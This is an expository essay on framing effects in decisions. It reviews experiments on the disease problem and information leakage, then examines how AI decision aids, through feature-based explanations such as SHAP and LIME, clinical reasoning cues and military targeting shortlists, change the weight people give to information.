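Steiger and Kühberger's estimates ranged from d = 0.16 to d = 0.91, or from about 8 to 41 points, depending on the design of the experiment. In the 2022 metastudy, the effect persisted in almost all cases when the subject changed between human lives, animals, crops and money, and when the amounts were multiplied by anything from a tenth to ten. It was smaller when the gamble's probabilities were extreme, such as 1% or 99%, a pattern that *Probabilities and the Risky-Choice Framing Effect* examines further.

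Time pressure tends to increase framing effects, and deliberation tends to reduce them. Researchers have had little success predicting who is susceptible. Kühberger finds no consistent link with thinking style and little with numeracy, and any effect of age is small at best. When he and his colleagues paid people real money, the usual effect appeared only with the larger payoffs. With small ones, people gambled under both wordings.

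Advice can also shrink the effect. Druckman added a party endorsement to the disease problem and a specialist's recommendation to the choice between surgery and radiation. The Simply Psychology article reports that a credible endorsement sharply reduced or removed the framing effect in both cases. People who have a recommendation they trust need to rely less on the wording, but they then depend on the recommendation being good.

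Experience may work in a similar way, but the results conflict. In *Risky choice framing by experience* (2021), Kühberger reviews three studies in which people learned about the two disease programmes by drawing sample outcomes. The framing effect was weaker in two studies and reversed in the third. Kühberger objects that people drew summaries such as "200 people saved", whereas in reality they would experience one person living or dying. Someone who drew individual fates would see about one survivor in three under either programme and could not tell which programme was the sure one, so on his account the sense of a "sure" option comes only from the description.

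### Deleting parts of the gamble

The size of the effect changes much more when the description includes more or less of each option. In the standard problem, the description of the sure programme includes the 200 people saved but omits the other 400, while the description of the gamble includes both possible outcomes. Researchers have used this imbalance to test prospect theory against its rivals.

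According to fuzzy-trace theory, which the psychologists Valerie Reyna and Charles Brainerd developed, people reduce numbers to their gist. "200 people will be saved" becomes "some people will be saved", and the gamble becomes "some people will be saved or nobody will". Saving some people is better than saving nobody, so people take the sure programme. In the deaths version, they compare "some people will die" with "some people will die or nobody will", and they prefer the gamble because it offers a chance that nobody dies.

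Suppose an experimenter deletes the words "a 2/3 probability that no people will be saved". In prospect theory an outcome of zero has a value of zero, so the deletion should make no difference. In fuzzy-trace theory the comparison with "nobody" produces the effect, and deleting it should make the effect disappear. Kühberger and Tanner ran this test in 2010, and Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Risky choice framing with various problem descriptions*, repeated it. DeKay's experiment covers the same ground. His participants each made four choices, about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire, and he varied which parts of the options they read. These are the shares that chose the gamble:

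| Description | Gain wording | Loss wording | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 24% | 48% | 24 |
| Gamble without its zero part | 37% | 30% | −7 |
| Gamble with only its zero part | 11% | 82% | 71 |
| Both options in full | 25% | 35% | 10 |

Removing the zero part eliminated the framing effect and even slightly reversed it. Leaving only the zero part roughly tripled the effect. Prospect theory doesn't predict either result, although it has never specified what people infer from an incomplete description.

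The bottom row is hard for fuzzy-trace theory to explain. When people read that 200 will be saved and 400 will not, the "some" and "nobody" comparisons cancel out, so the theory predicts no effect. Earlier experiments usually found none, but they typically had fewer than 100 participants for these full descriptions. DeKay and Dou (2024), in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly (but Only Partly) From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, unexpectedly found an effect with 97 people. DeKay repeated the comparison with 477 people and found the effect again.

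DeKay prefers a version of the explicated valence account, which Tombu and Mandel proposed in 2015. On this account, people like an option most when they read only its good side, less when they read both sides, and least when they read only its bad side. DeKay and Dou score these descriptions +1, 0 and −1, then subtract the sure option's score from the gamble's. In the standard gain problem, the gamble's description gives both sides and the sure option's gives only the good side, so the result is 0 − 1 = −1, which favours the sure option. In the standard loss problem, the sure option's description gives only the bad side, so the result is 0 − (−1) = +1, which favours the gamble.

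This scoring also predicts no effect when both options appear in full. DeKay revised it by assuming that "400 people will not be saved" sounds less bad than "no people will be saved". From his data he estimated that the milder phrase has 0.61 times the weight of the harsher one, which implies that the effect for full descriptions should be 1 − 0.61 = 0.39 times the standard one. The observed effects were 9.9 and 23.7 percentage points, a ratio of 0.42, but the match is only rough because his model uses log-odds. The revised version also fitted DeKay and Dou's earlier data better than the other valence and fuzzy-trace models did. But DeKay hadn't preregistered it, so it needs a test on new data.

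### "At least 200"

The psychologist David Mandel argued in 2014 that people's choices depend on how they interpret the numbers. A listener told that 200 people will be saved can naturally take this as "at least 200", since some of the other 400 might survive too. The sure programme is then better than the gamble, which saves 200 on average. In the deaths version, "at least 400 people will die" makes the sure programme worse than the gamble, which has 400 expected deaths. People who switch from the sure programme to the gamble would then be choosing the better option both times.

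Mandel found that people most often read the numbers as "at least" in sure options that were only half described, as his argument requires. Describing both options in full removes this ambiguity, and in DeKay's experiment it cut the effect from 24 points to 10. The "at least" reading could therefore account for more than half of the standard effect, but the valence account predicts a similar drop. Neither Mandel's reading nor the original valence account explains the remaining 10 points.

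Another objection from McKenzie and his colleagues is that framing effects also occur with gambles for money, where few people would take a sure gain of $100 to mean at least $100.

### What a speaker's choice of words reveals

Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie point out that speakers don't pick their words at random. People are more likely to call a cup "half empty" if it used to be full, so the phrase gives a listener evidence about the cup's history. Sher and McKenzie call this information leakage.

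A speaker's choice of frame can also reveal their opinion. Managers give more money to research teams described by their success rate. To find out why, Sher and McKenzie had people read about an outstanding team or a poor one and describe its record to a manager. People were more likely to mention the number of successes when the team was outstanding. A manager who hears about successes therefore has some reason to think the speaker rates the team highly.

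Listeners pick up these signals without being told to look for them. Sher and McKenzie gave people a full cup of water and an empty one, and asked them to pour half the water into the empty cup and then place either "a half-empty cup" or "a half-full cup" at the edge of the table. Both cups now held the same amount, but people chose the cup that had been full more often when asked for a half-empty cup.

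This doesn't yet prove that such inferences cause framing effects. Leong and colleagues (2017) tested that with a basketball player who "made 40% of shots" or "missed 60% of shots":

1. One group rated the player's value to a team and showed the usual effect, with higher ratings for "made".
2. Another group estimated how a typical player performs. They tended to guess a lower success rate for typical players if they had read "made".
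3. People in a final group read that the player made 40% of his shots and missed 60%, so neither half was hidden. Each also saw a typical-player estimate from someone in the previous group.

People in the final group never saw a frame, but they rated the player higher if their estimate came from someone who had read "made". The inferences alone were enough to reproduce the framing effect. In a further experiment, people who knew a lot about basketball showed a much smaller effect, presumably because they already knew how often a typical player scores. But the wording of a medical treatment's results affected these same people as much as everyone else.

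Speakers' choice of frame also depends on habits unrelated to their opinions. In the experiments in *The Framing Preference for Large and Increasing Components*, people describing a fixed state of affairs consistently preferred to name the larger part, and its size mattered more than whether it had been growing. A doctor might say "85% survive" mainly because 85 is more than 15. The wording would then be a weaker signal of how this treatment compares with others than it would be if the two parts were equal, as in a half-filled cup.

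Leakage explains attribute framing well, but it doesn't obviously explain the disease problem, as McKenzie and his colleagues acknowledge. Each version of the problem describes both programmes with the same word, either "saved" or "die", and nobody has shown why a speaker who chose "saved" would be recommending the sure programme over the gamble.

Language cannot explain every framing effect. Marsh and Kacelnik (2002) trained 14 starlings to expect either one pellet of food or seven, and then let them choose between a certain four pellets and an even chance of two or six. Kühberger reports that the birds' choices depended on what they were used to, much as human choices depend on gains and losses. Other researchers dispute whether the birds treated the outcomes as gains and losses. If they did, a reference point can affect choices without a speaker or ambiguous numbers. Kühberger concludes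 that even risky-choice framing has several causes, which seems right given how much the results of these experiments differ.

### From "choices differ" to "people err"

McKenzie and his colleagues argue that treating a framing effect as an error means assuming that the descriptions give the listener the same information and that the listener's preferences are complete.

"85% survive" and "15% die" are logically equivalent. But if doctors tend to quote survival rates for treatments that do better than usual, the wording gives a patient evidence about the treatment, and the patient may be right to respond to it. In an experiment, the researcher assigns the wording at random, so it carries no such evidence. Participants usually don't know that, and they apply a habit that works well in ordinary conversation.

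Complete preferences are a strong requirement. For any two options, a person must either prefer one or be exactly indifferent, in which case the smallest improvement to either would settle the choice. For the lung-cancer patient discussed earlier, the better treatment depended on whether the first year got 50% or 60% of the weight. A patient who feels only that the right weight lies somewhere in between has no ranking of the two treatments. If one wording would lead him to choose surgery and another to choose radiation, neither choice would go against anything he values.

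Kahneman and Tversky replied to arguments of this kind that people themselves wanted to give consistent answers. They gave no figures, and later evidence is mixed. Frisch (1993) asked people who had changed their answer to the disease problem whether the two versions should be treated the same. In one experiment 69% said yes, and in another 47% did. In work not yet published, McKenzie and his colleagues asked whether a patient should be influenced by a doctor's choice between "80% cured" and "20% remain sick". Just over half of participants thought it would be in the patient's interest. Reading arguments for and against description invariance made no significant difference. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) used another approach and got rather different results, so it is still unclear what people want on reflection.

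However, neither hidden information nor vague preferences can justify the popular answer to Tversky and Kahneman's paired gambles, which left people worse off whether or not they were lucky. McKenzie and his colleagues accept that such an answer is an error, but doubt that many real decisions have this structure. Their doubt is reasonable for a single choice between treatments, but less so for a long series of related choices, such as an investor's, where decisions that are each defensible can add up to an avoidable loss.

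### Bermúdez's defence and the reply

The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez goes further and argues that a person can rationally value the same thing differently under two descriptions while knowing that they describe the same thing. His example is Agamemnon, who in Greek tragedy must decide whether to sacrifice his daughter Iphigenia to the goddess Artemis. The killing would be both obedience to Artemis and the murder of his child. Each description gives him a real reason, one for doing it and one against, and he has no higher principle that settles which reason should prevail. Bermúdez thinks a rational person in this position should be able to consider the choice under both descriptions and compare them. A person's preference may change with the frame because they have that ability.

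Kühberger replies that this is much harder to accept for descriptions that differ only in their arithmetic. If a project has a 70% chance of success, calling it a 30% chance of failure adds no new reason for or against it. Agamemnon's two descriptions bring up different considerations, which makes his case closer to emphasis framing. McKenzie and his colleagues are more sympathetic but note that Bermúdez doesn't use his theory to explain simple risky-choice effects.

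The disease problem may lie somewhere in between. McKenzie and his colleagues suggest that one person might want to guarantee some survivors and another to keep open the chance that everyone survives, and that the wording could bring either goal to mind. But Bermúdez's rational agent considers both frames, so his argument gives little support to the choice of someone who receives one frame and never thinks of the other.

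### When the adviser is a machine

Leakage has a direct consequence for decision aids. Suppose that half of all new treatments are better than the usual one, and that a doctor quotes survival for 80% of the better treatments and 40% of the worse ones. (These figures are invented.) When she quotes survival, the probability that the treatment is better than usual is:

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 67%

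When she quotes mortality, it falls to 25%. A patient who feels more hopeful after hearing the survival figure is drawing a sound conclusion from how the doctor talks.

If a hospital's software quotes survival for every treatment because a programmer wrote the template that way, the probability stays at 50% whatever the patient reads. A patient who interprets the software's wording as he would the doctor's will be too optimistic about every treatment, although each figure is correct. If the software chose between the two wordings at random, the wording would be just as uninformative, but some patients would be too optimistic and others too pessimistic. The same thing can happen when a doctor reads the software's sentence aloud and the patient assumes she chose the wording.

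An AI's wording may still carry information. An LLM learns from text that people wrote, and it may have picked up their habit of describing good things positively. Researchers would have to measure how closely each model's choice of frame tracks the facts. A company that sells a treatment could also have its chatbot always quote the success rate, in which case the wording would reveal the company's interests but give no information about the treatment.

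If a patient has incomplete preferences, with no settled view on surgery or radiation, either choice may be fine for him, however the screen words the options. But doctors vary in how they describe those options, while a single template pushes thousands of patients the same way. The concern is that its writer may have a large influence on how many of them have surgery, even if no individual patient has made a mistake.

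## How explanations change the weight people give to each variable

As the lung-cancer example showed, a decision aid can change a choice by changing how much weight people give each variable, even if the facts and their wording stay the same. It can do this by explaining its predictions. Companies and regulators increasingly expect AI systems to give reasons for their outputs. The most common kind in practice is the feature-based explanation, which lists how much each variable contributed to a prediction.

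A better test of whether an explanation does harm is whether it moves the weights people give to variables further from the truth. Description invariance is the wrong test because an explanation adds information.

### How software divides a prediction into shares

A hypothetical model predicts the price of a German apartment, in euros per square metre, from its city, whether it has a balcony, and how many people in the district vote for the Green party. The average prediction is €9,600. For a Frankfurt apartment with a balcony, in a district with many Green voters, it predicts €11,000. A feature-based explanation divides the €1,400 difference among the three variables.

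SHAP, one of the two best-known methods, uses a rule from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among its players. It adds the variables one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change in the prediction that each one makes. (With many variables there are too many orders to try, so the software estimates the averages.) Suppose that Frankfurt alone adds €400 and a balcony alone adds €200, but that together they add €800, because the model prices balconies higher in Frankfurt. Green voters always add €600. The shares are then:

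- City: €400 when it comes before the balcony and €600 when it comes after. Each happens in three of the six orders, so the share is €500.
- Balcony: €200 before the city and €400 after it, so the share is €300.
- Green voters: €600 in every order.

Added to the average, the shares give the prediction:

€9,600 + €500 + €300 + €600 = €11,000

LIME, the other method, generates many imaginary apartments that differ slightly from the real one and records the model's prediction for each. It then fits a simple linear formula to these predictions, giving the most weight to the apartments most similar to the real one. *Expl(AI)ned* (Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz, 2023) points out that the two methods can give slightly different shares for the same prediction. A designer's choice of method can therefore make one variable look more important than another, much as emphasis framing does.

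The shares describe the model, not the housing market. Green voters may tend to live near the city centre, and a model that also had the distance to the centre could make the same predictions while giving voters almost no share. In that case, a landlord would gain nothing by persuading the neighbours to vote Green, but it is easy to mistake the shares for causes. In *EUCA*, a 2021 study of explanations for ordinary users, one participant thought the explanations showed what to change, ["so you could target the biggest factors"]. The study calls this a causal illusion and suggests that designers warn people about it.

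The shares that an explanation assigns to variables can also misrepresent the model. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that explanation methods of this kind replace a complex model with a simpler approximation, and that users have no way to check the result. Participants in *CoAX* (2026) often looked only at the largest bars on the screen, and some became confused and ignored the explanation.

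### The investment game

Bauer and colleagues tested whether these shares change how people weigh information, including after the AI is gone. They recruited 607 people online to play an investment game. Each player had 10 units of money, read ten characteristics of a borrower, such as patience and competitiveness, and chose whether to keep the money or invest it. Those who invested ended the round with 20 units if the borrower repaid them and nothing if not. The borrowers were real people who had made their decisions in an earlier study.

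Participants made 10 decisions alone, then 20 with an AI's help, then 10 more alone about the same borrowers as in the first stage. In the middle stage, one group saw only the AI's prediction of whether the borrower would repay, while the other saw the same predictions with coloured LIME bars for the ten characteristics. Participants got no feedback between decisions.

A weight is not directly observable, so the researchers estimated it from how strongly each characteristic was linked to the decision to invest. They measured the effect of the explanations as:

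(change in weight with explanations) − (change in weight with predictions only)

They did not interpret the results for four characteristics, including gender, which had carried significant weight in only one of the groups before the AI appeared. For three of the others, the explanations had these effects:

| Characteristic | What the LIME bars showed | Change in weight with the bars visible | Change in weight afterwards |
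|---|---|---|---|
| Competitiveness | Strong evidence against repayment | +240.0% | +148.6% |
| Patience | Strong evidence for repayment | +94.6% | +59.4% |
| Agreeableness | Almost no influence | −44.7% | No significant change |

The percentages are relative to the original weights, so the 240% change may look larger than it was. Players initially gave by far the most weight to agreeableness. Predictions without explanations tended to reduce the weight of every characteristic while they were on the screen, presumably because people relied on the prediction instead. These predictions had no significant lasting effect.

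The explanations also made people's decisions worse. These are the shares of decisions that earned the player the most money:

| | Before | With the AI | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 60.3% | 63.1% | 62.7% |
| Prediction and explanation | 60.7% | 57.5% | 56.5% |

Explanations did most of their damage in decisions about the most competitive borrowers. When the AI predicted that one of them would repay, players with explanations refused to invest 46.5% of the time, compared with 21.2% for players who saw only the prediction. For other borrowers, the two groups overruled the AI about equally often. The prediction already took competitiveness into account, so a player who rejected it because the explanation showed a long bar for competitiveness was in effect counting that trait twice.

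Players were wary of highly competitive borrowers from the start, and the explanations made them warier. This wariness continued without the AI, although it had little basis in fact. The most competitive borrowers repaid 77.4% of the time, and the others repaid 79.8% of the time.

The AI was right about 69% of the time. That was better than the players, but always investing, regardless of the information, would have been right nearly 80% of the time. The experiment therefore shows that people can adopt weights that hurt them. It is weaker evidence of what would happen with an excellent model.

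### The apartment study

In their other experiment, Bauer and colleagues asked 153 people from the German property industry, with an average of 13.8 years' experience, to estimate apartment prices. The three conditions this time were no aid, a prediction alone, and a prediction with SHAP values in euros. Only the city, the balcony and the share of Green voters varied between apartments.

Before and after the aided stage, the experts used sliders to enter how much each of the three variables added to or took off the price. This measured their beliefs directly. On average, a belief moved by €166 without an aid, €165 with bare predictions and €299 with explanations. The researchers described the change with a simple formula:

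later belief = a × earlier belief + (1 − a) × explanation

Explanations raised the last weight, 1 − a, by about 0.25. Suppose an expert thought that having many Green voters added €200, and then saw a SHAP value of €652. If she gave the explanation a weight of 0.25, her new belief would be 0.75 × €200 + 0.25 × €652 = €313.

The size of the shift depended on whether the explanation agreed with what the expert already believed. Bauer and colleagues counted the two as agreeing if both had the same sign, for example if both put a positive value on a balcony. The table gives the estimated change in an expert's later belief for each extra €100 in the SHAP value:

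| Earlier beliefs | Explanation disagreed | Explanation agreed |
|---|---|---|
| All | €30 | €47 |
| Held with low confidence | €34 | €45 (difference not significant) |
| Held with high confidence | €15 | €45 |

Bauer and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to accept information more readily when it fits one's existing views. They see the same bias in the investment game, where players went back to relying on agreeableness once the bars were gone. The small size of the agreeableness bar can't fully explain this, because players gave agreeableness less weight while they could see the bar.

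They argue that a rational person, updating by Bayes' rule, would give an explanation equal weight whether or not it agreed with their own view. But this assumes the person already knows how reliable the AI is. The experts had no feedback on the AI's accuracy, so one of their few clues was whether its figures looked sensible. An experienced agent who reads that a balcony lowers the price has some reason to distrust the AI, and more if she is sure of her own view. We would expect the pattern in the table from confirmation bias, but also from a reasonable person judging an unfamiliar adviser.

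Inattention is a less likely cause. According to *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people probably skip the details of an explanation when the AI agrees with their first choice. If the property experts had done that, the agreeing explanations should have influenced them less.

Whatever its cause, the asymmetry could widen disagreements between people. Bauer and colleagues imagine recruiters using an AI whose explanations sometimes show that being a woman counted against an applicant. Recruiters who already believe that women are less productive would become surer of it, while the others would hardly change their views. The researchers suggest that companies could show explanations of such sensitive variables only to developers.

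At the end of the study, each expert priced an apartment in Chemnitz without any aid. Chemnitz is a mid-sized city in eastern Germany with a very different housing market, and the AI's training data did not include it. These are the average estimates per square metre:

| Condition in the earlier stage | Few Green voters | Many Green voters |
|---|---|---|
| No aid | €4,752 | €5,231 |
| Prediction only | €5,141 | €4,600 |
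| Prediction and explanation | €3,140 | €6,092 |

Experts who had seen explanations put a price difference of €2,952 between the two kinds of district, while the SHAP values for Frankfurt and Cologne implied a difference of only about €1,265. The groups were small and the differences in the right-hand column were only marginally significant, so the exact size of the gap means little. Still, the effect came from the experts who had changed their minds most about Green voters, which suggests that they had applied what they learned in one market to another.

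*Rules or Weights?* (2026) describes something similar in an experiment where people had to work out which change to a case would alter an AI's prediction. Once participants no longer saw the explanations, some just repeated a change that had worked before, although it might not suit the new case.

### Which information changed which part of a physician's thinking

Weights are only one part of a decision, and a decision aid usually shows several kinds of information at once. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues, 2026) calls each piece a reasoning cue. The paper studies the treatment of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Physicians treating it must decide how much fluid to give or remove and whether to use drugs that raise blood pressure.

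After observing six intensive-care teams, the researchers asked 25 physicians in specialist training to think aloud about four real cases, three with an AI display and one without. The software found the 100 most similar past patients and used them to produce eight kinds of cue, which the displays combined in different ways.

| What the display showed | What it tended to change |
|---|---|
| Any mention of a treatment | The options the physician considered |
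| Features that were unusual for similar patients | The assessment of the patient's condition |
| Features that were typical of similar patients | Nothing that the researchers observed |
| A middling risk score | The priority of gathering more information |
| Few past clinicians had chosen the physician's plan | Confidence in that plan |
| Better predicted outcomes for one treatment | The choice between plans already in mind |
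| No difference in predicted outcomes | Willingness to follow one's usual practice |
| A recommended treatment | The plan, which physicians accepted, adapted or rejected |

Mentioning a treatment seems to have influenced physicians even when the AI gave no argument for it, though the numbers are small. For a man with worsening breathing, 12 of the 19 physicians whose display mentioned diuretics, drugs that remove fluid, considered giving them, and nine gave them. Only one of the six physicians without a display considered them.

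The unusual-features cue is the closest to a feature-based explanation, but it did not work as it might have in the investment game. For one patient, it highlighted a history of heart-valve disease, a reason to be careful with fluids. Four of the five physicians who saw this looked for more evidence, found a recent heart scan that showed no current disease, and decided she could tolerate more fluid, the opposite of what the cue implied. None of the six physicians without a display gave her more than a litre. Unlike the investors, who had nothing to check a LIME bar against, the physicians could check the highlighted fact against the rest of her record.

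Sivaraman and colleagues also use their approach to explain why earlier studies disagree about which explanations help. Chen and colleagues found that people decided better with examples of similar cases than with feature-based explanations, and Prinster and colleagues found the reverse for chest X-rays. The layout may have mattered more than the type of explanation. In Chen's study, the feature display gave every variable equal visual weight, while the examples came with information on whether the AI had been right. Prinster's study highlighted one region of the X-ray in its feature display and provided only one example.

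The sepsis study did not measure how large these influences were. Most displays contained several cues, so it is hard to be sure which one was responsible. The study also can't show whether the physicians' decisions improved, since these cases had no agreed right answer.

### Learning or distortion

People who adopt the weights an AI gives to each variable may be learning a real pattern that experts missed, or a mistake the AI picked up from a coincidence in its training data. The change in their weights could look the same in both cases.

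How far people move towards an explanation's figure also affects whether their estimates improve. Suppose a balcony really adds €300, an expert thinks it adds €100, and the AI's explanation gives a figure of €600. If she moves a quarter of the way towards that figure, her estimate becomes €225, which is closer to the truth even though the AI's figure was badly wrong. If she adopts the AI's figure, her error grows from €200 to €300.

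To tell learning from distortion, researchers have to know the true relationship between each variable and the outcome. They must also measure how people weight each variable before they use the aid and after they lose access to it, and test them on new cases, including some where the model's pattern fails. They need one group that sees only the predictions, to separate the effect of the explanation from that of the advice. Ideally another group would get a meaningless explanation. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses an experiment on spotting deceptive texts in which people's decisions improved even when the display highlighted words at random.

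The investment game meets most of these requirements, and its results suggest distortion. But the researchers did not vary whether the AI's weights were right, so they could not show that better weights would have helped. In the apartment study, explanations changed participants' beliefs considerably but did not significantly change the accuracy of their price estimates.

Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Be Fooled*, varied whether the explanations were correct. They asked 160 people to identify the architectural styles of buildings with no help, with correct AI advice alone, or with correct advice plus either a correct or an incorrect explanation. People who read incorrect explanations did worse both while they had the AI's help and when they later worked alone, and they picked up flawed ways of telling the styles apart. Since the advice was correct, the harm must have come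 from the explanations. These were written explanations about buildings, so the study is only indirect evidence about numerical shares.

Baer and colleagues controlled the accuracy of an explanation more finely, but they tested a different kind of understanding. Their 200 participants learned to predict how a simulated AI would classify line graphs, using highlights that covered 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the region the AI used. Participants predicted the AI less well at 70% and 55% than at 100%, and the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Even with perfect highlights, only some participants did well, and some of those described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI was using. More importantly, if the AI relied on a false pattern, someone could score perfectly on this test and still learn something false about the world.

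Other studies differ on whether people learn anything lasting from explanations. In *Confident Teacher, Confident Student?* (2024), explanations helped people classify images while the AI was present but had no notable long-term benefit, and people tended to copy the AI's mistakes. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) reports that people's own skills can improve when explanations compare the AI's choice with the one a person would probably have made. Lasting benefits may therefore depend on the type of explanation and on whether the AI teaches people something they could not easily see for themselves.

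People may not be able to spot a bad set of weights by reading the explanation. *Transferable XAI* (2026) suggests that experts might lose trust in an AI whose weights contradict their knowledge, while other users might not notice, but it did not test this. *When more precision is worse* (2026) tested how people judge an AI from the concepts it uses to recognise a scene. Participants did not rate an AI lower for using irrelevant features alongside the relevant ones, and they rated it higher when it used irrelevant features instead of the relevant ones.

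## Numbers and shortlists in military targeting decisions

In the investment game and the apartment study, researchers could compare people's decisions with real repayments and prices. A commander weighing civilian deaths against the value of a military target has no such measure to check the decision against, even afterwards. A decision aid can still give the commander numbers and a ranked list, which may look more exact than the judgement they replace.

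Armed forces already use AI to inform targeting decisions. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) cites reports that in the US war against Iran, software gave senior commanders targeting information within minutes, rather than the hours or days this used to take.

### The proportionality rule

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, contains the proportionality rule of international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war. An attack is unlawful if the attacker expects it to cause civilian deaths, injuries or property damage that would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The test depends on what the commander could reasonably have known beforehand, so a strike that kills more people than expected is not automatically unlawful.

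The treaty does not define "excessive", and civilian harm and military advantage share no unit. Suppose a strike would probably kill four civilians and delay an enemy advance by two days. Comparing these arithmetically requires deciding how many lives a day's delay is worth. At 1.5 lives a day, the delay is worth three lives, which is less than the harm, but at 2.5 it is worth five, which is more. The treaty contains no such rate, and even if it did, harm greater than the advantage would not necessarily be "excessive".

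*Human/Machine(-Learning) Interactions, Human Agency and the International Humanitarian Law Proportionality Standard* (Woodcock, 2024) treats proportionality as a standard rather than a rule in the strict sense. Anyone with a radar gun can apply a rule such as a speed limit, but a standard needs judgement in each case. Lawyers ask what a reasonable military commander would have concluded, and two reasonable commanders may disagree.

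Besides meeting the proportionality test, the attacker must take constant care to spare civilians and take every feasible precaution to avoid or reduce harm to them, such as choosing another weapon or time of day. Only the harm that remains is weighed against the expected military advantage.

### From data to a decision

In a hypothetical case, an enemy command post is on the ground floor of an apartment building with 150 residents, next to a pumping station that supplies a district with water. A planning team uses an AI system to assess a strike.

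A decision support system can only use data that somebody has collected. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), tools that estimate damage combine figures on urban density with the location of critical infrastructure. A map built from this data would include a pumping station, but perhaps not the hospital that depends on its water, and it would miss families who moved into a building last week. The law requires planners to consider indirect and delayed effects before they attack, as the ICRC's *Deciding under algorithms* (2026) explains. The ICRC's *The problem of algorithmic bias in AI-based military decision support systems* (2024) identifies the choice of data as the first of four stages at which bias can enter. If the screen shows only the data the system has, a commander has no sign that anything is missing.

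The system then estimates the harm. Suppose it predicts six civilian deaths. That figure could be the average of two very different possibilities:

0.8 × 2 deaths + 0.2 × 22 deaths = 6 deaths

An estimate of six deaths from a strike can be the average of a four-in-five chance of two deaths and a one-in-five chance of 22. The single number does not show the risk of 22 deaths. It also leaves out injuries, lost homes and damage to the water supply. Dorsey (2025), in *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting?*, notes that existing estimation models often omit secondary explosions and longer-term effects.

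The choice between "6 of 150 residents will die" and "144 of 150 residents will survive" is framing in the strict sense, because the two statements are equivalent. Research on attribute framing suggests that the strike would look more acceptable in the second version. The estimate of six deaths could also act as an anchor. If a late report says that a school has opened in the building, the commander should perhaps make a new estimate, but may just add a little to six.

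Next, the system ranks possible targets. A ranking shows their order but not how much they differ, so the command post may be only slightly ahead of the second target. It can also hide how strong the evidence is. A target that is very valuable if the intelligence is right may appear above one that is less valuable but certain. Dorsey suggests that a place at the top of the list can itself anchor a commander's view of how much a target matters.

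Somebody must also decide how confident the system has to be before it adds a target to the list. Israel's forces have used the Gospel and Lavender systems to produce targeting recommendations in Gaza. Journalists initially reported that operators had only seconds to decide on each of Lavender's targets. Kahn and colleagues think this was probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. If so, commanders made the most important choice when they chose that level, before operators saw any individual target.

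Suppose the planning team sees three courses of action: a large bomb expected to kill 25 people, a smaller one expected to kill six, and a still smaller one expected to kill five that might leave the command post working. The large bomb makes six deaths look restrained, much as the €9.00 beer in the earlier example made the €6.50 one look reasonable. The shortlist leaves out waiting until most residents have gone to work, sending soldiers, and not attacking. Dorsey objects that a commander may not learn how many alternatives existed or how the system chose between them.

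Finally, the commander decides. The law still holds the commander responsible for the judgement, but the people who collected the data, built the model, set the confidence level and drew up the shortlist have already made much of it by influencing which harms count and how much. A commander with plenty of time could reopen these questions. Under pressure, automation bias makes the commander more likely to accept the smaller bomb without doing so.

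Little of this is unique to AI. Human staff also select information and prepare shortlists, and armies estimated civilian casualties with simpler software long before they used machine learning. AI lets armies process many more targets, which leaves less time to review each one unless they add reviewers.

### Casualty cut-off values

A non-combatant casualty cut-off value is the largest number of expected civilian deaths that a commander may accept in a strike without asking a more senior officer. With a value of ten, the commander in the example could approve the smaller bomb but would have to refer the larger one to a more senior officer. The United States sometimes set the value at zero, and in its campaign against Islamic State it varied the value with the type of target and the density of the area.

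The history is uncertain. In an article published online in January 2026 for a 2025 volume of the *International Review of the Red Cross*, Dorsey writes that the United States introduced these values in 2011. But she also mentions reports of a threshold of thirty in Operation Iraqi Freedom, which ran from 2003 to 2010. Both can be true only if the United States introduced a formal version of an older practice in 2011. She adds that the Pentagon had dropped the values from its doctrine by 2018 because they were ineffective, though few details are public.

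As the military lawyer Geoffrey Corn explains it, the cut-off value was meant to determine when commanders should refer a decision to a superior, not how many deaths are lawful. Dorsey argues that the number nevertheless comes to serve as a measure of acceptable harm. Suppose the cut-off is ten expected deaths, and waiting until mid-morning would cut the expected deaths from six to two. If waiting is feasible, the law requires it, whatever the cut-off. But a team that has already seen "6, limit 10" may feel no need to ask whether it could wait.

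This is plausible, and prospect theory offers another reason to expect it. Six estimated deaths are four below a limit of ten but one above a limit of five, so the limit could become a reference point that makes the same estimate seem like good or bad news. But this is an inference from research on other decisions, and Dorsey doesn't measure the effect on commanders. An anchor could also have the opposite effect from the one she fears. For example, a limit of zero might make commanders more reluctant to accept any deaths.

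Dorsey argues more broadly that cut-off values belong to a long military habit of trusting what can be counted. During the Vietnam War, the US military used the Hamlet Evaluation System to turn measures such as enemy presence into a score for how far it had pacified the countryside. Subjective inputs and manipulated data made the scores unreliable. Dorsey thinks AI extends this habit at greater speed and encourages commanders to treat proportionality as a quantity to optimise. She warns that the accepted level of harm could rise gradually over repeated operations.

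Gunneflo and Noll (2023) argue in *Technologies of Decision Support and Proportionality in International Humanitarian Law* that proportionality thinking and AI decision support fit together easily because both rest on cost-benefit analysis. If that is right, the software applies a method the law already encourages, since balancing harm against advantage leads people to count both.

### Systems that recommend and systems that inform

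Woodcock distinguishes decision aids that recommend from those that inform. A recommending aid would indicate to the commander whether an attack is likely to be proportionate. An informing aid might estimate how many civilians are in an area or flag intelligence that seems relevant. She discusses the recommending kind as a hypothetical and sets aside whether anyone could build it.

Her argument is about human agency, by which she means people's involvement in a practice such as legal reasoning. Commanders, legal advisers and courts share an understanding of what is reasonable, which they acquire through training and experience and revise by arguing about cases. A person who applies the proportionality standard takes part in that practice, so she does not place agency only in the mind of one commander.

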